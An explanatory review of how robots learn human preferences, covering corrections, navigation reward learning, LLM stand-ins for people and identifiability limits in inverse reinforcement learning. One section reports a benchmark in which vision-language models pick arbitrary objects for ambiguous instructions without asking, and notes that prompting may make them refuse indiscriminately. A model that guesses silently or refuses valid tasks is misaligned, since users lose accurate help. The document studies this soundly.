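*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested this idea on 876 corrections from an existing dataset, in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up objects and put them down. Each correction was turned into two sets of comparisons. In the first, the corrected path is assumed to be better than the path it replaced at each of 30 matched points. In the second, the robot's behaviour is assumed to have got steadily worse until the person intervened, so each moment was better than the next. A neural network then learned scores that agreed with these comparisons,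 without assuming that the corrected path was the best possible.

The researchers could not directly observe what people wanted, so they tested the scores on two related tasks, working out where the robot was supposed to put the object and predicting how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. The corrected paths were especially useful for working out the location, while the moments before the correction were especially useful for predicting its timing. In preliminary runs with one of the settings chosen for the final tests, timing predictions from scores learned from those moments were off by about 0.9 seconds on average.

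The system that used both sets of comparisons did significantly better on both tasks than a version of an earlier method. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. But on neither task was it significantly better than using only the set that worked best for that task, so its main advantage is that a single system can do both.

A robot that expects a correction could slow down or ask a question before anyone has to grab it. Nobody has tried this yet with Wang and Fitzgerald's method, and their study only analysed recordings. The method's scores also depend on features that engineers choose in advance, such as how directly the arm moves towards its goal. If people tend to step in when a mug begins to tip, a robot without a feature for tilt might learn roughly when they intervene, but it would have to link the interventions to some other feature.

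### Robots that go ahead anyway

Asking also requires a robot to recognise that it doesn't understand. Many newer robots take spoken or written instructions and plan with a *vision-language model*, an AI model that works with both images and text. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models hold back when they should.

One benchmark contains 6,069 instructions for 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets. A robot should not carry out any of the instructions as given. Some refer to an object that isn't there, or to "the wooden block" when there are several. Others are physically impossible or contradict themselves, and some depend on a preference that isn't visible in the photograph, such as "Hand me my favorite drink". The robot should abstain and either express uncertainty or ask for clarification.

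The best of the six main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39 per cent of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5 per cent, and the lowest rate was 9.2 per cent. On average, the models abstained 41 per cent of the time when the object was missing but less than 3 per cent when several objects fitted the description, usually picking one instead. When the researchers sorted GPT-5.4's failures, the largest group was 964 such arbitrary choices. In another 110 cases, the model treated a personal preference as a visible property of an object.

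Giving models more time to reason made them abstain less often, possibly because they used the extra time to find ways around the problem. Changing the instructions they received before each task had a much larger effect. The table shows how often two models abstained on a subset of 1,000 tasks.

| Added to the model's instructions | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.2% | 15.4% |
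| A policy that says when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples of abstaining | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The new prompts may not be as easy a repair as they look, because the benchmark contains no instructions that a robot should carry out. A robot that refused everything would score 100 per cent, so we cannot tell from the results whether the prompts made the models more discerning or only more reluctant. Bobu and colleagues avoided this gap in their user study by including tasks in which the robot should learn from the push. A household robot that asks "Which mug?" when there is only one on the table would soon annoy its user, who might switch the questions off.

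The benchmark also uses still images and ends with the model's first response, so it doesn't test whether a model that asks for clarification can use the answer. In the drinks example, the robot would need to learn from the reply which drink its user likes, and preferably remember her preference the next time she asks.

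## Learning navigation preferences from what people say

A delivery robot passes too many strangers to ask each one how it should move. Engineers can instead use recorded paths to learn how pedestrians move, or ask people in advance how a robot should move and train it on their answers. Three recent systems take the second approach, learning from people's answers about camera frames, from takeovers by human operators, and from preferences stated in ordinary language.

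### Yes-or-no questions about a camera frame

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) started with recordings of people steering robots by remote control around a university campus in Texas. Annotators looked at images from the robot's camera and answered five questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving badly. They labelled about 107,000 frames, and could carry their answers forward until the scene changed. The researchers added about 33,000 frames of their own, including some 100 short runs that they cut off just before a collision or other unsafe behaviour.

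For each frame, the program compares 25 actions, made up of five speeds and five rates of turning. It scores a speed v by how close it is to the operator's speed, v\*:

P(v) ∝ exp(−|v − v\*| / τ)

It scores turning in the same way and multiplies the two results. The number τ depends on the annotator's answers. Suppose the operator drove at 1 metre per second and the alternatives are 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. With τ at 0.2, the operator's speed gets 50 per cent of the probability, and 0.6 and 1.4 get 7 per cent each. With τ at 1, the operator's speed gets 25 per cent, and 0.6 and 1.4 get 17 per cent each. If an annotator reports danger, the researchers replace the operator's action with a correction, usually a slower speed and a sharp turn.

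A neural network then learns to give each action a reward so that the rewards reproduce the ranking. The training applies Luce's rule repeatedly, first to the choice of the top action, then to the choice of the best of those left, and so on. If three actions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67 per cent chance of ranking top and the second then has a 73 per cent chance of beating the third, so the whole ranking has a probability of 49 per cent.

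Seneviratne and colleagues call this learning from human preferences, but an annotator who says a robot can turn left has not said that it should. The operator's own action ranks first unless someone reports danger, so the reward depends at least as much on how operators drove as on what annotators said.

The researchers tested the reward on a real wheeled robot, with ten runs per method in each of three places. The table shows how many runs reached the goal without a collision.

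| Method | Crossing with pedestrians | Pavement in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the HALO reward | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Policy trained on a reward written by engineers | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard planner with lidar | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Standard planner with the HALO reward | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The HALO reward clearly beat the engineers' reward, though other engineers might have written a better one. Outdoors, the standard planner did as well as HALO without any preference data. It failed in the hallway because its lidar did not detect the glass, which is a problem of perception rather than preference.

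In low light, the policy trained on the HALO reward also tended to pass closer to pedestrians than the planner using the same reward, so the reward alone did not determine how much room the robot gave people. The researchers measured how closely the robot's path matched a human operator's, which does not show what the pedestrians thought of the path.

### Operators who take over

*From Imitation to Alignment* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowPilot, a system for robots that travel long distances on pavements. FlowPilot first learned to imitate 300 hours of driving by human operators, who steered 281 robots by remote control in several cities. It predicts a path for the next four seconds from a single camera and a rough GPS goal. To do this, it gives each of 64 typical paths a probability, chooses one, and adjusts it to the scene.

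An operator then watches the robot drive and takes over when its planned path looks unsafe or inconsiderate. Each takeover gives the program a pair of paths, the operator's, x⁺, and the robot's, x⁻. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(k · [log P(x⁺) − log P(x⁻)])

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and k is a constant. When k is 1, σ gives P(x⁺) / (P(x⁺) + P(x⁻)). Suppose the robot gave 60 per cent probability to squeezing past a pedestrian and 20 per cent to waiting, and the operator made it wait. σ then gives 0.2 / 0.8, or 25 per cent, and training raises this by shifting probability towards waiting. A further penalty keeps the robot from moving too far from what it learned by imitation.

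In simulation, a conventional planning program took over when the robot strayed more than a metre from a reference route or came close to a collision or the edge of the pavement, so no human preferences were involved. The researchers tested three simulated robots, each on 300 stretches of 20 metres. The table compares each robot before and after training on the takeovers.

| Simulated robot | Success | Collisions | Left the pavement |
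|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the training data | 42% → 55% | 43% → 31% | 1% → 14% |
| First altered robot | 29% → 44% | 64% → 43% | 7% → 13% |
| Second altered robot | 24% → 35% | 21% → 49% | 1% → 16% |

After training, the second altered robot succeeded more often but also collided more than twice as often. It had apparently run out of time in 54 per cent of trials before training, and it never did afterwards. The success rate alone would not show that the robot had gone from timid to reckless.

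The researchers also tested the system on real pavements, over 16 routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. Training on takeovers cut the share of the distance driven by the operator from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent and roughly halved the number of takeovers per kilometre. Takeovers also fell in a larger test, which covered 17.8 kilometres at dusk and at night.

These are the most extensive real-world results of the three systems, but an operator decides what counts as a failure, and the robot was trained to satisfy the same kind of judgement. A pedestrian who steps into the gutter to let the robot past may be annoyed without giving the operator any reason to intervene.

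### From a wish to four numbers

The system in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* lets a user say what she wants, for example "Please keep clear of my path around me!" A vision-language model first describes the scene, including the type of room, the lighting and whether anyone is present. A language model then turns the request into a written rule for that kind of scene, and the user can read and change the rule. A second language model converts the relevant rules into four weights between 0 and 1, for route efficiency, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. The robot's driving policy was trained to handle different weights, so it can adapt without further training.

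To test the last step, the researchers wrote down the weights they considered right for 27 scenes. The best language model differed from these weights by 0.10 on average and the worst by 0.44, nearly half the scale.

In a separate study, 24 participants looked at pictures of rooms, said how a robot should move there, and rated the rules that two language models wrote from their answers. The better model's rules scored 6.35 out of 7 for how easy they were to understand. But the participants never saw a robot follow the rules, so they could judge only whether the rules matched what they had said.

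The researchers ran the robot tests separately, using preferences they chose themselves, with five runs per condition in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket. Asking the robot to stay away from people worked, but it had a side effect in the kitchen.

| Wish | Average speed | Average distance from the person | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 m/s | 1.42 m | 3.26 m |
| Stay away from people | 0.09 m/s | 2.01 m | 3.88 m |
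| Take an efficient route | 0.09 m/s | 1.94 m | 2.96 m |

The researchers count the last row as a success because the path was the shortest. But at these speeds the trip took about 33 seconds instead of 14, so most people probably wouldn't call it efficient.

The system is also slow to respond to changes. It takes almost 10 seconds to describe a scene and another 3 to set the weights. The policy keeps avoiding collisions during that time, but someone who walks through the kitchen may have left before the robot starts giving her more room.

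### Preferences that physics may rule out

A stated preference may also be impossible to satisfy. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints*, using household chores such as clearing a table or unloading a car. Their robot learns from instructions and from how a person rearranges things afterwards. A language model summarises the person's preferences and plans the task. A second program works out exact positions and reports problems such as collisions, so that the language model can revise its plan.

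The researchers measured how stable and compact the arrangements were, how long the plans were and whether the robot could carry them out. They also measured how closely the learned preference matched the real one, and how well the robot applied it to new scenes. In tasks with plain boxes and cylinders, giving the language model examples raised the similarity between the learned and real preferences from 0.47 to 0.95 and the score for new scenes from 67 to 85, but stability hardly changed. Language models were poor at the geometry. A method that relied on one to position three to five objects on a table succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the program that calculated the positions.

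A real robot arm also tidied a table, but only as a demonstration. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, such as laying objects flat instead of stacking them. Participants scored pictures of the results against these preferences, not their own. The study calls this value alignment, but it concerns preferences rather than values as this report uses the term.

### Who gets asked

| System | Whose judgements shaped the robot | Test on a real robot |
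|---|---|---|
| HALO | Operators and annotators | 10 runs per method in each of 3 places |
| FlowPilot | Operators | About 2.8 km, then 17.8 km |
| Wishes into weights | Researchers, in the robot tests | 5 runs per condition in 3 places |
| Household chores | Researchers | Demonstration only |

The people in these groups are not the pedestrians a robot meets on the pavement. An operator may try to be considerate, but she also has to get the robot to its destination, so her corrections reflect both what she thinks pedestrians will accept and what completes the trip.

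Judgements collected in one place may also be wrong elsewhere. Seneviratne and colleagues note that their robot preferred to pass pedestrians on the right, "consistent with social norms", which is the norm in Texas, where the recordings were made. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, point out that people in the United States, Spain and Germany prefer to walk on the right, while people in Singapore, Japan and India keep left. They also cite a large study which found that the distance people prefer to keep from others varies with country, age and gender.

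Their own dataset covers eight sites in five countries, with about 29 hours of robot recordings and 43 hours of pedestrian tracks filmed from above. Seven of the sites are university campuses and the eighth is a science museum. The dataset is much more varied than one from a single campus in Texas, but it probably still includes few frail elderly people or small children.

Even with a perfectly representative sample, a robot would still need a way to combine people's answers. If nine people accept a robot passing at 0.5 metres and one wants it to stay 2 metres away, the average is 0.65 metres. A robot that keeps this distance gives nine people more room than they need and the tenth far too little. It would make more sense to ask each bystander what they would object to than what they would like best.

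Of the three systems, only the one that turns spoken preferences into weights could, in principle, be used by a passer-by just by talking to it. But it stores each rule by the type of scene, not by who asked for it, and replaces old rules that conflict with a new one. If two people in the same kitchen want different things, the robot follows whoever spoke last. The researchers suggest that the robot should check with the user before resolving such conflicts.

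### Language models as stand-ins for the public

Asking people for their preferences is slow and expensive, so some engineers use a program or a model instead. *SPLC* (2026) trains a robot on preferences that a program generates by comparing pairs of paths on three criteria the designers chose, including safety and progress towards the goal. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) describes systems in which a model recommends a considerate movement based on the scene, and the planner penalises departures from it.

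*From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o as "a proxy for the average human". GPT-4o picked the most considerate of several possible paths drawn on camera images, and the researchers trained a smaller, faster model on 4,851 of these choices. They tested their system on a real four-legged robot in four social situations, such as people posing for a photograph. The robot spent less time in people's personal space with their system than with the alternatives they tested.

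Researchers often check such models by measuring how often they agree with people. *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) compares each model's answers about a scene with those of at least five people. Agreement is a sensible measure, but a model can score higher by always giving the majority answer. Suppose three out of five people think a robot should wait and two think it should go. A model that always answers "wait" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time. One that varies its answers in the same proportions as the people do represents them better, but agrees only 52 per cent of the time.

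*InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reproduce this variety. It gave 100 people descriptions of a companion robot at home and asked which of several behaviours they would prefer, accept or reject. Each person answered about 40 of the 210 scenarios. Seven models answered all of them, each playing 16 different personalities.

With equal numbers of answers, people chose 4.7 different behaviours per scenario on average, while the models chose between 2.1 and 3.5. Giving a model 16 personalities therefore did not make its choices as varied as people's. On average, only about half of the people chose the most popular behaviour in a scenario.

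The models did better when they stood in for an average person. The behaviour that most of GPT-5.6 Sol's personalities chose matched an individual's first choice 41 per cent of the time, close to the maximum of 49 per cent possible when giving everybody the same answer. But in 12 per cent of cases the person had explicitly marked the model's choice as inappropriate, so a robot that relied on these choices would bother many pedestrians in a day.

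The benchmark doesn't involve navigation, and its authors all work for a robotics company. The questionnaire was in Chinese, and the situations were written descriptions. People's answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each person one question twice, 43 people gave the same first choice both times and 56 gave a different one. Some may have been inattentive and others may have changed their minds, but we can't tell these apart from a single repeated question. A language model can plausibly help a robot avoid widely disliked behaviour, but this evidence counts against using one to find out what a varied public wants.

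### What words and movements can correct in each other

People can judge situations that nobody has walked through, including some that nobody should. Seneviratne and colleagues' annotators could say that a robot was about to hit something without the collision having to happen. People can also say how close a robot may come to them, which recordings made without a robot cannot show.

A statement can also correct a misleading movement. The robot that blocked its user's way in the hallway became 89 per cent sure that she hardly minded detours. Suppose it asks her, and she says she does mind. If someone who minds would say so 80 per cent of the time, and someone who hardly minds would claim to mind 10 per cent of the time, the robot's belief that she hardly minds falls back to 50 per cent, where it started.

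But answers depend on the question and on what the person can see. In one of Seneviratne and colleagues' images, the operator turns sharply left, possibly into oncoming traffic. The researchers suggest the operator may have known about something outside the frame, such as a person approaching. Someone judging only the image could easily call the turn a mistake, even though the movement may reflect information the image lacks.

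People's movements can also be used to check the preferences they state when they only imagine a robot. Someone looking at a photograph may say that a robot should stay 2 metres away from her, then walk past a real one at 80 centimetres every day without slowing down. She may have got used to it, or the aisle may be too narrow to leave more space. Her movements don't show that her answer was wrong, but they are a good reason to ask her again when she is next to the robot.

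### Scenes that the labels do not cover

The HALO network gives every image a reward, even one unlike its training data, with nothing like a low β to warn that the reward may be unreliable. The researchers found that the robot sometimes avoided an obstacle, then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of the camera's view. A change in lighting could make the robot hit things it had avoided before. Some versions of the network were better outdoors and others were better around people indoors, which the researchers could find out only by testing them.

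FlowPilot tends to stop when it has difficulty. It got stuck in a narrow passage between pedestrians and other robots, and at a crossing where a pedestrian stayed nearby. Stopping is usually safer than guessing, but both times the robot needed a person to get it moving again. He and colleagues conclude that FlowPilot needs to be better at inferring what people intend, so training on preferences did not remove the need to predict people's intentions.

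The system that takes wishes in words can fail less visibly. If its vision-language model misses a person or detects one who isn't there, the weights change for no good reason. The system can also record a wish that its four weights cannot express. Suppose a mother tells the robot never to drive between her and her child. The language model can store that as a clear rule, which she can read and confirm. But the closest the robot can come to obeying is to raise the weight on distance from people, and if mother and child are far enough apart, it may still drive between them.

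## What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Many of the failures so far came from something the robot lacked, such as a goal, a feature or an account of its own effect on people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a robot with a complete list of possible objectives could watch its user for ever and still not know what she wants.

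### One detour, three explanations

The woman who once walked round her robot now goes through the kitchen every morning, even when the robot is in another room. The test described earlier suggests that she prefers the longer route, but at least three explanations fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the kitchen route and plans well | Kitchen 1 point, hallway 0 | Takes the route with the highest score |
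| She dislikes it and plans perversely | Kitchen −1 point, hallway 0 | Takes the route with the lowest score |
| She is indifferent and follows a habit | Both routes 0 points | Takes the kitchen route whatever the scores |

All three explanations predict that she will go through the kitchen tomorrow, so a robot that only has to keep out of her way can use any of them. Then she sprains her ankle, and the robot has to push her to breakfast in a wheelchair. It should go through the kitchen if the first explanation is true and along the hallway if the second is. If the third is true, either route will do.

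### Why watching for longer does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann start from the premise that a person's behaviour has two sources. One is her objective, R. The other is her *planner*, p, which turns any objective into a policy, π, and contains all her good judgement, biases and habits. An observer sees only the result:

p(R) = π

They then make the robot's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows π completely, so it can predict what she would do in every situation, including those it has never seen.

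Even this doesn't rule out any objective. For any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces the policy π, as in the habit explanation. The researchers call the proof trivial.

More observations cannot help the robot choose between the surviving pairs of planner and objective, because they all predict her actions with the same probabilities. These probabilities cancel when the robot applies Bayes' rule, so the odds between any two pairs never change. If the robot starts with odds of four to one in favour of a liking for the kitchen over habit, the odds will still be four to one after ten thousand mornings.

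Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are less serious. A robot that can't tell whether a person has strong preferences or just chooses consistently can still infer how she ranks the routes. A robot that has only seen her in an empty hall can learn more by watching her in a crowded one. But more observation can't settle which of the three explanations of the detour is right, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation while differing about what is good for her.

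Hedging doesn't solve the problem either. If the route a person prefers is worth 10 points to her and the other is worth nothing, a robot that chooses by coin toss loses 5 points on average, whichever route she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that if every objective remains possible, then whatever the robot does, its loss under some objective is at least half the worst possible loss.

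### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the usual version of this rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so one ten bits longer starts out 1,024 times less likely.

Anyone who has a planner and an objective can work out π from them, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. All three explanations of the detour, extended to the rest of her life, come close to that minimum. The program for habit needs only π and an objective that is zero everywhere. The program for good planning needs π, a rule that gives 1 point to whatever action π specifies, and an instruction to pick the highest score. The perverse version adds two minus signs, so the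 rule gives −1 point to that action and the instruction is to pick the lowest score.

In this extended form, even the first explanation is absurd, because it implies that she wanted to do everything she ever did, including leaving the house without her keys. A sensible explanation would include how much she likes the light in the kitchen, how often she acts out of habit, and how badly she misjudges the time when she is late. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such an explanation to be much longer. They mention a well-known bias in which irrelevant numbers change how much people will pay, and note that a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

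The claim that the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is longer is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

Another part of the argument doesn't depend on this conjecture. An engineer could take any sensible explanation, reverse the objective and make the planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer. A robot therefore can't use simplicity to tell what she wants from its exact opposite.

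The length of a program depends on the programming language, and some language will have a one-character name for the true explanation. The researchers acknowledge this objection but reply that in any reasonable language, a short program can reverse a sign or pick the highest score. They concede that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

### Assumptions that people already make

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The researchers call these *normative assumptions* and hope that if designers gave a robot a few, it could infer the rest from data.

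The robots in earlier sections already rely on an assumption about how people plan. When θ is a list of weights, the Boltzmann formula uses only the product of β and the weights, so a β of −1 with every weight's sign reversed predicts exactly the same paths as a β of 1 with the original weights. A negative β describes someone who tends to choose the paths they value least. Engineers consider only values of β from 0 upwards, which rules out such a person before the robot has observed anyone's movements.

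Common sense supports that choice. If the woman planned perversely in everything, her care around a hot stove would mean she wanted to burn her hand. A robot can reject the perverse explanation of her detour if it knows that people don't want burns and assumes that she plans the same way everywhere.

Both assumptions are necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a planner can combine different rules for different situations, so in principle she could plan well at the stove and perversely in the hallway. The robot also learns little about habit from watching her at the stove, because most people act from habit in some places and not in others.

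People also differ in what they consider reasonable. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, people changed their minds about which choice was rational. A robot whose designers relied on their own idea of a sensible choice could misjudge a user who grew up elsewhere.

### What she says and how she leaves the house

The woman could tell the robot, "I only go that way because I always have." Formally, speaking is another action, and a perverse planner could make her say the opposite of what she means. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is much easier to defend than a complete theory of how they plan.

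An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example in which a person's reasoning would be better evidence of her motives than her behaviour. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her call fits both motives, but someone who could follow her reasoning would see whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. A robot can't observe its user's thoughts, and even if it could, it would need to know what they referred to.

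*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) proposes that robots can also infer what people want from the state of their home. If a robot that has never watched the residents finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a room, they have probably been taking care to walk round it. Suppose people who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on 5 per cent of their walks through the room, and people who did care on 0.1 per cent. After 50 walks, the vase would have an 8 per cent chance of still standing if people didn't care about it, and a 95 per cent chance if they did. A robot that starts from even odds and finds the vase standing would then be 93 per cent sure that people care about it.

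To make this inference, the robot has to reconstruct what people probably did, so it still needs a model of how they choose. For example, a robot that ignored the effort of cleaning might wrongly conclude from a dusty shelf that someone likes dust.

### Choosing a route without choosing an explanation

Sometimes the robot can act well without knowing which explanation is true. Suppose the woman has told it that her detour isn't a habit, which leaves two possibilities. Either the kitchen route is worth 10 points to her and the hallway 0, or the other way round. A route through the garden is worth 7 in both cases. If the robot chooses the kitchen or the hallway, its choice could be 10 points worse for her than the best route, while the garden is only 3 points worse in either case.

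*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli, 2025) shows that the best objective to give a robot may be one that does not fit the evidence. In the wheelchair example, an objective that gives the kitchen and the hallway 5 points each would send the robot through the garden, although neither remaining explanation scores the routes that way.

This works only because earlier assumptions left few objectives that could explain the behaviour. If every objective were still possible, one of them would make the garden the worst choice.

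### Which errors are harmless

Any model of human choice that a robot uses will be at least slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless. They assume unlimited data, so the robot finds an objective that makes its model reproduce the person's behaviour exactly. They compare this objective with the person's real one by two standards. The weaker standard requires the two objectives to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

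| The robot's model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| She always chooses the best action | None | None, and even a correct model can't recover the ranking |
| Boltzmann model | Any, if the actions she takes most often are the best ones | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

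In the third model, which is related to the maximum entropy method, a person maximises her score plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

If a robot only has to learn which option a user prefers, the Boltzmann model can work even when her choices are erratic. Suppose she takes her favourite of two routes 60 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 90. The robot will still learn which route she prefers. But if she usually takes the other route out of habit, the robot will wrongly conclude that she prefers that one.

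All three models infer the wrong values if they are wrong about how much she discounts the future. Suppose she is beside a stool worth 1 point, and a better chair worth 1.5 points is five steps away. If each step takes 10 per cent off the value of sitting down, the chair is worth only 0.89 to her from where she stands, so she usually takes the stool. A robot that assumes 1 per cent per step will conclude that the chair itself is worth 0.93, however long it watches. It will therefore bring her the stool when she asks for a seat, although she would prefer the chair.

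This result is about exact agreement, and Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount to give a nearly correct objective. If she really discounted by 2 per cent per step, the robot would value the chair at 1.43 points and bring the right seat. But small errors still matter when two options are close in value. If the chair were worth 1.04 points, the same error would make the robot choose the stool.

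The difficulty can disappear when a person cares only about reaching a single goal, because the discount then does not affect which policy is best. This is another reason robots can infer people's destinations more safely than their preferences.

Mistakes about what her actions lead to are just as harmful. Even if the robot's model is perfect, the guarantee covers only the setting in which the robot watched her. If the effects of actions change, none of the three models ensures that the best policies for the inferred objective will still be the right ones. Those effects may change as soon as a robot on wheels takes over a task from a person on foot.

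### How far off the answer can be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how far the inferred θ can be from the true θ when the robot's model of the person is nearly right. They measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is 0 when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as they diverge.

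In the worst case, if a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any speed or direction, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred θ. In the researchers' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. But if her θ is very close to 0, she also greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval can be so narrow that her choices have almost exactly the probabilities the robot expects. If the one number the robot sees falls inside it, the robot infers that she prefers high numbers.

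The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, because her quirk has to affect precisely the actions that the robot sees. For better-behaved people, they prove an upper limit:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The left side averages over the recordings the robot might have made, and the right side over the states that the person visits. The constant c describes how sharply an action's probability falls as θ moves away from the value that best explains it. If c is 4 and the model's error is 0.02, the average squared error in θ is at most 0.01, so θ is typically off by no more than 0.1. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error but reduces the limit on the typical error by only about 30 per cent.

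The proof requires each action to have only one such peak. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that breaks this condition. On a grid of nine squares, moving up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. If the robot sees someone move up, θ could be in either range. The same could easily happen in a building where one corridor leads to two places.

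The proof also assumes that, given the right model of the person, the data would identify a single θ. It therefore doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that behaviour can't show which model is right.

### Tests with simulated and real mistakes

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary human biases cause the severe errors of the worst case. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby spot worth 1 point or continue past lava to a goal worth 3. Thirty per cent of her moves went in the wrong direction. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. The robot had to infer the goal's value, and its error grew gradually as its model of the person became less accurate. The researchers saw the same pattern in a computer game about landing a spacecraft.

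Ten real people also played the landing game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the robot a series of models of human play, ranging from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The robot inferred the landing pad's location more accurately as the model came closer to the imitation.

This is encouraging, but the robot had to infer only one number, and each model in the series moved straight towards the right answer. An engineer refining a model of real people can't be sure of moving in that direction. Hong and colleagues also don't guarantee how well the robot will act on the θ it infers, because small errors in θ can have large effects in some environments.

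### When mistakes reveal more

Irrational behaviour can also be useful evidence. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a robot can learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, if the robot has the right model of the bias.

A rational person takes the better of two routes every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. Someone who follows the Boltzmann model with a β of 1 takes it 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers the better route.

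Short-sightedness can have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible objectives. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars, whatever their objective. Among those who planned only three or five steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed left the road to overtake, and the rest merged. After watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the robot typically gave her true objective a probability of 25 per cent, no better than a guess. After watching one who planned three steps ahead, it typically gave 50 per cent.

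The researchers also tested eight kinds of bias in 20 randomly generated decision problems. Seven of the biases, at some strength, made a person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour.

The robot can lose this advantage if its model of the person is wrong. When it treated biased people as if they followed the Boltzmann model, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The robot then infers that the larger reward can't be much better.

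Often the robot only needed to know the kind of bias, not its strength, to do better than with the Boltzmann model. But the researchers say it needs a precise model to learn more from biased people than from rational ones. All the people in their study were simulated, partly because nobody could have checked what real participants wanted. The researchers suggest people might learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, which would at least tell the robot which bias to expect.

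### Planning with a simplified map

People can also choose sensibly based on a mental picture of their surroundings that leaves things out. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), by Sunayana Rane and colleagues, shows that a robot can systematically misjudge what people want if it ignores these omissions.

For example, a woman wants coffee, and two cafés sell it. The first seems to be 5 metres away, but a new barrier makes the walk 12 metres. The second is 8 metres away. She hasn't noticed the barrier and sets off for the first café. The robot compares two possibilities, that she likes both cafés equally and that she would walk 6 metres further for the first.

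With β set to 1 and a penalty of one point per metre, a robot that assumes she knows about the barrier raises its probability that she prefers the first café from 50 to 98 per cent after her first steps. If it allows an even chance that she has overlooked the barrier, the probability rises only to 66 per cent, because she may just have headed for the café that looked nearer.

Rane and colleagues propose that robots simultaneously infer what a person wants and how she sees the situation. Their experiments suggest that human observers do this too.

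### Learning how people choose

If nobody can write down an accurate model of how people choose, a robot might be able to learn one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), another paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, tested this by training a neural network to reproduce how a person plans. The robot still needed either some tasks in which it already knew the person's objective or an assumption that the person was close to rational.

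Learning the planner could work better than making a wrong assumption about it. But the network could only approximate the planning that conventional programs do exactly, and this reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it. The researchers concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, robots would need to combine data with what is already known about human biases.

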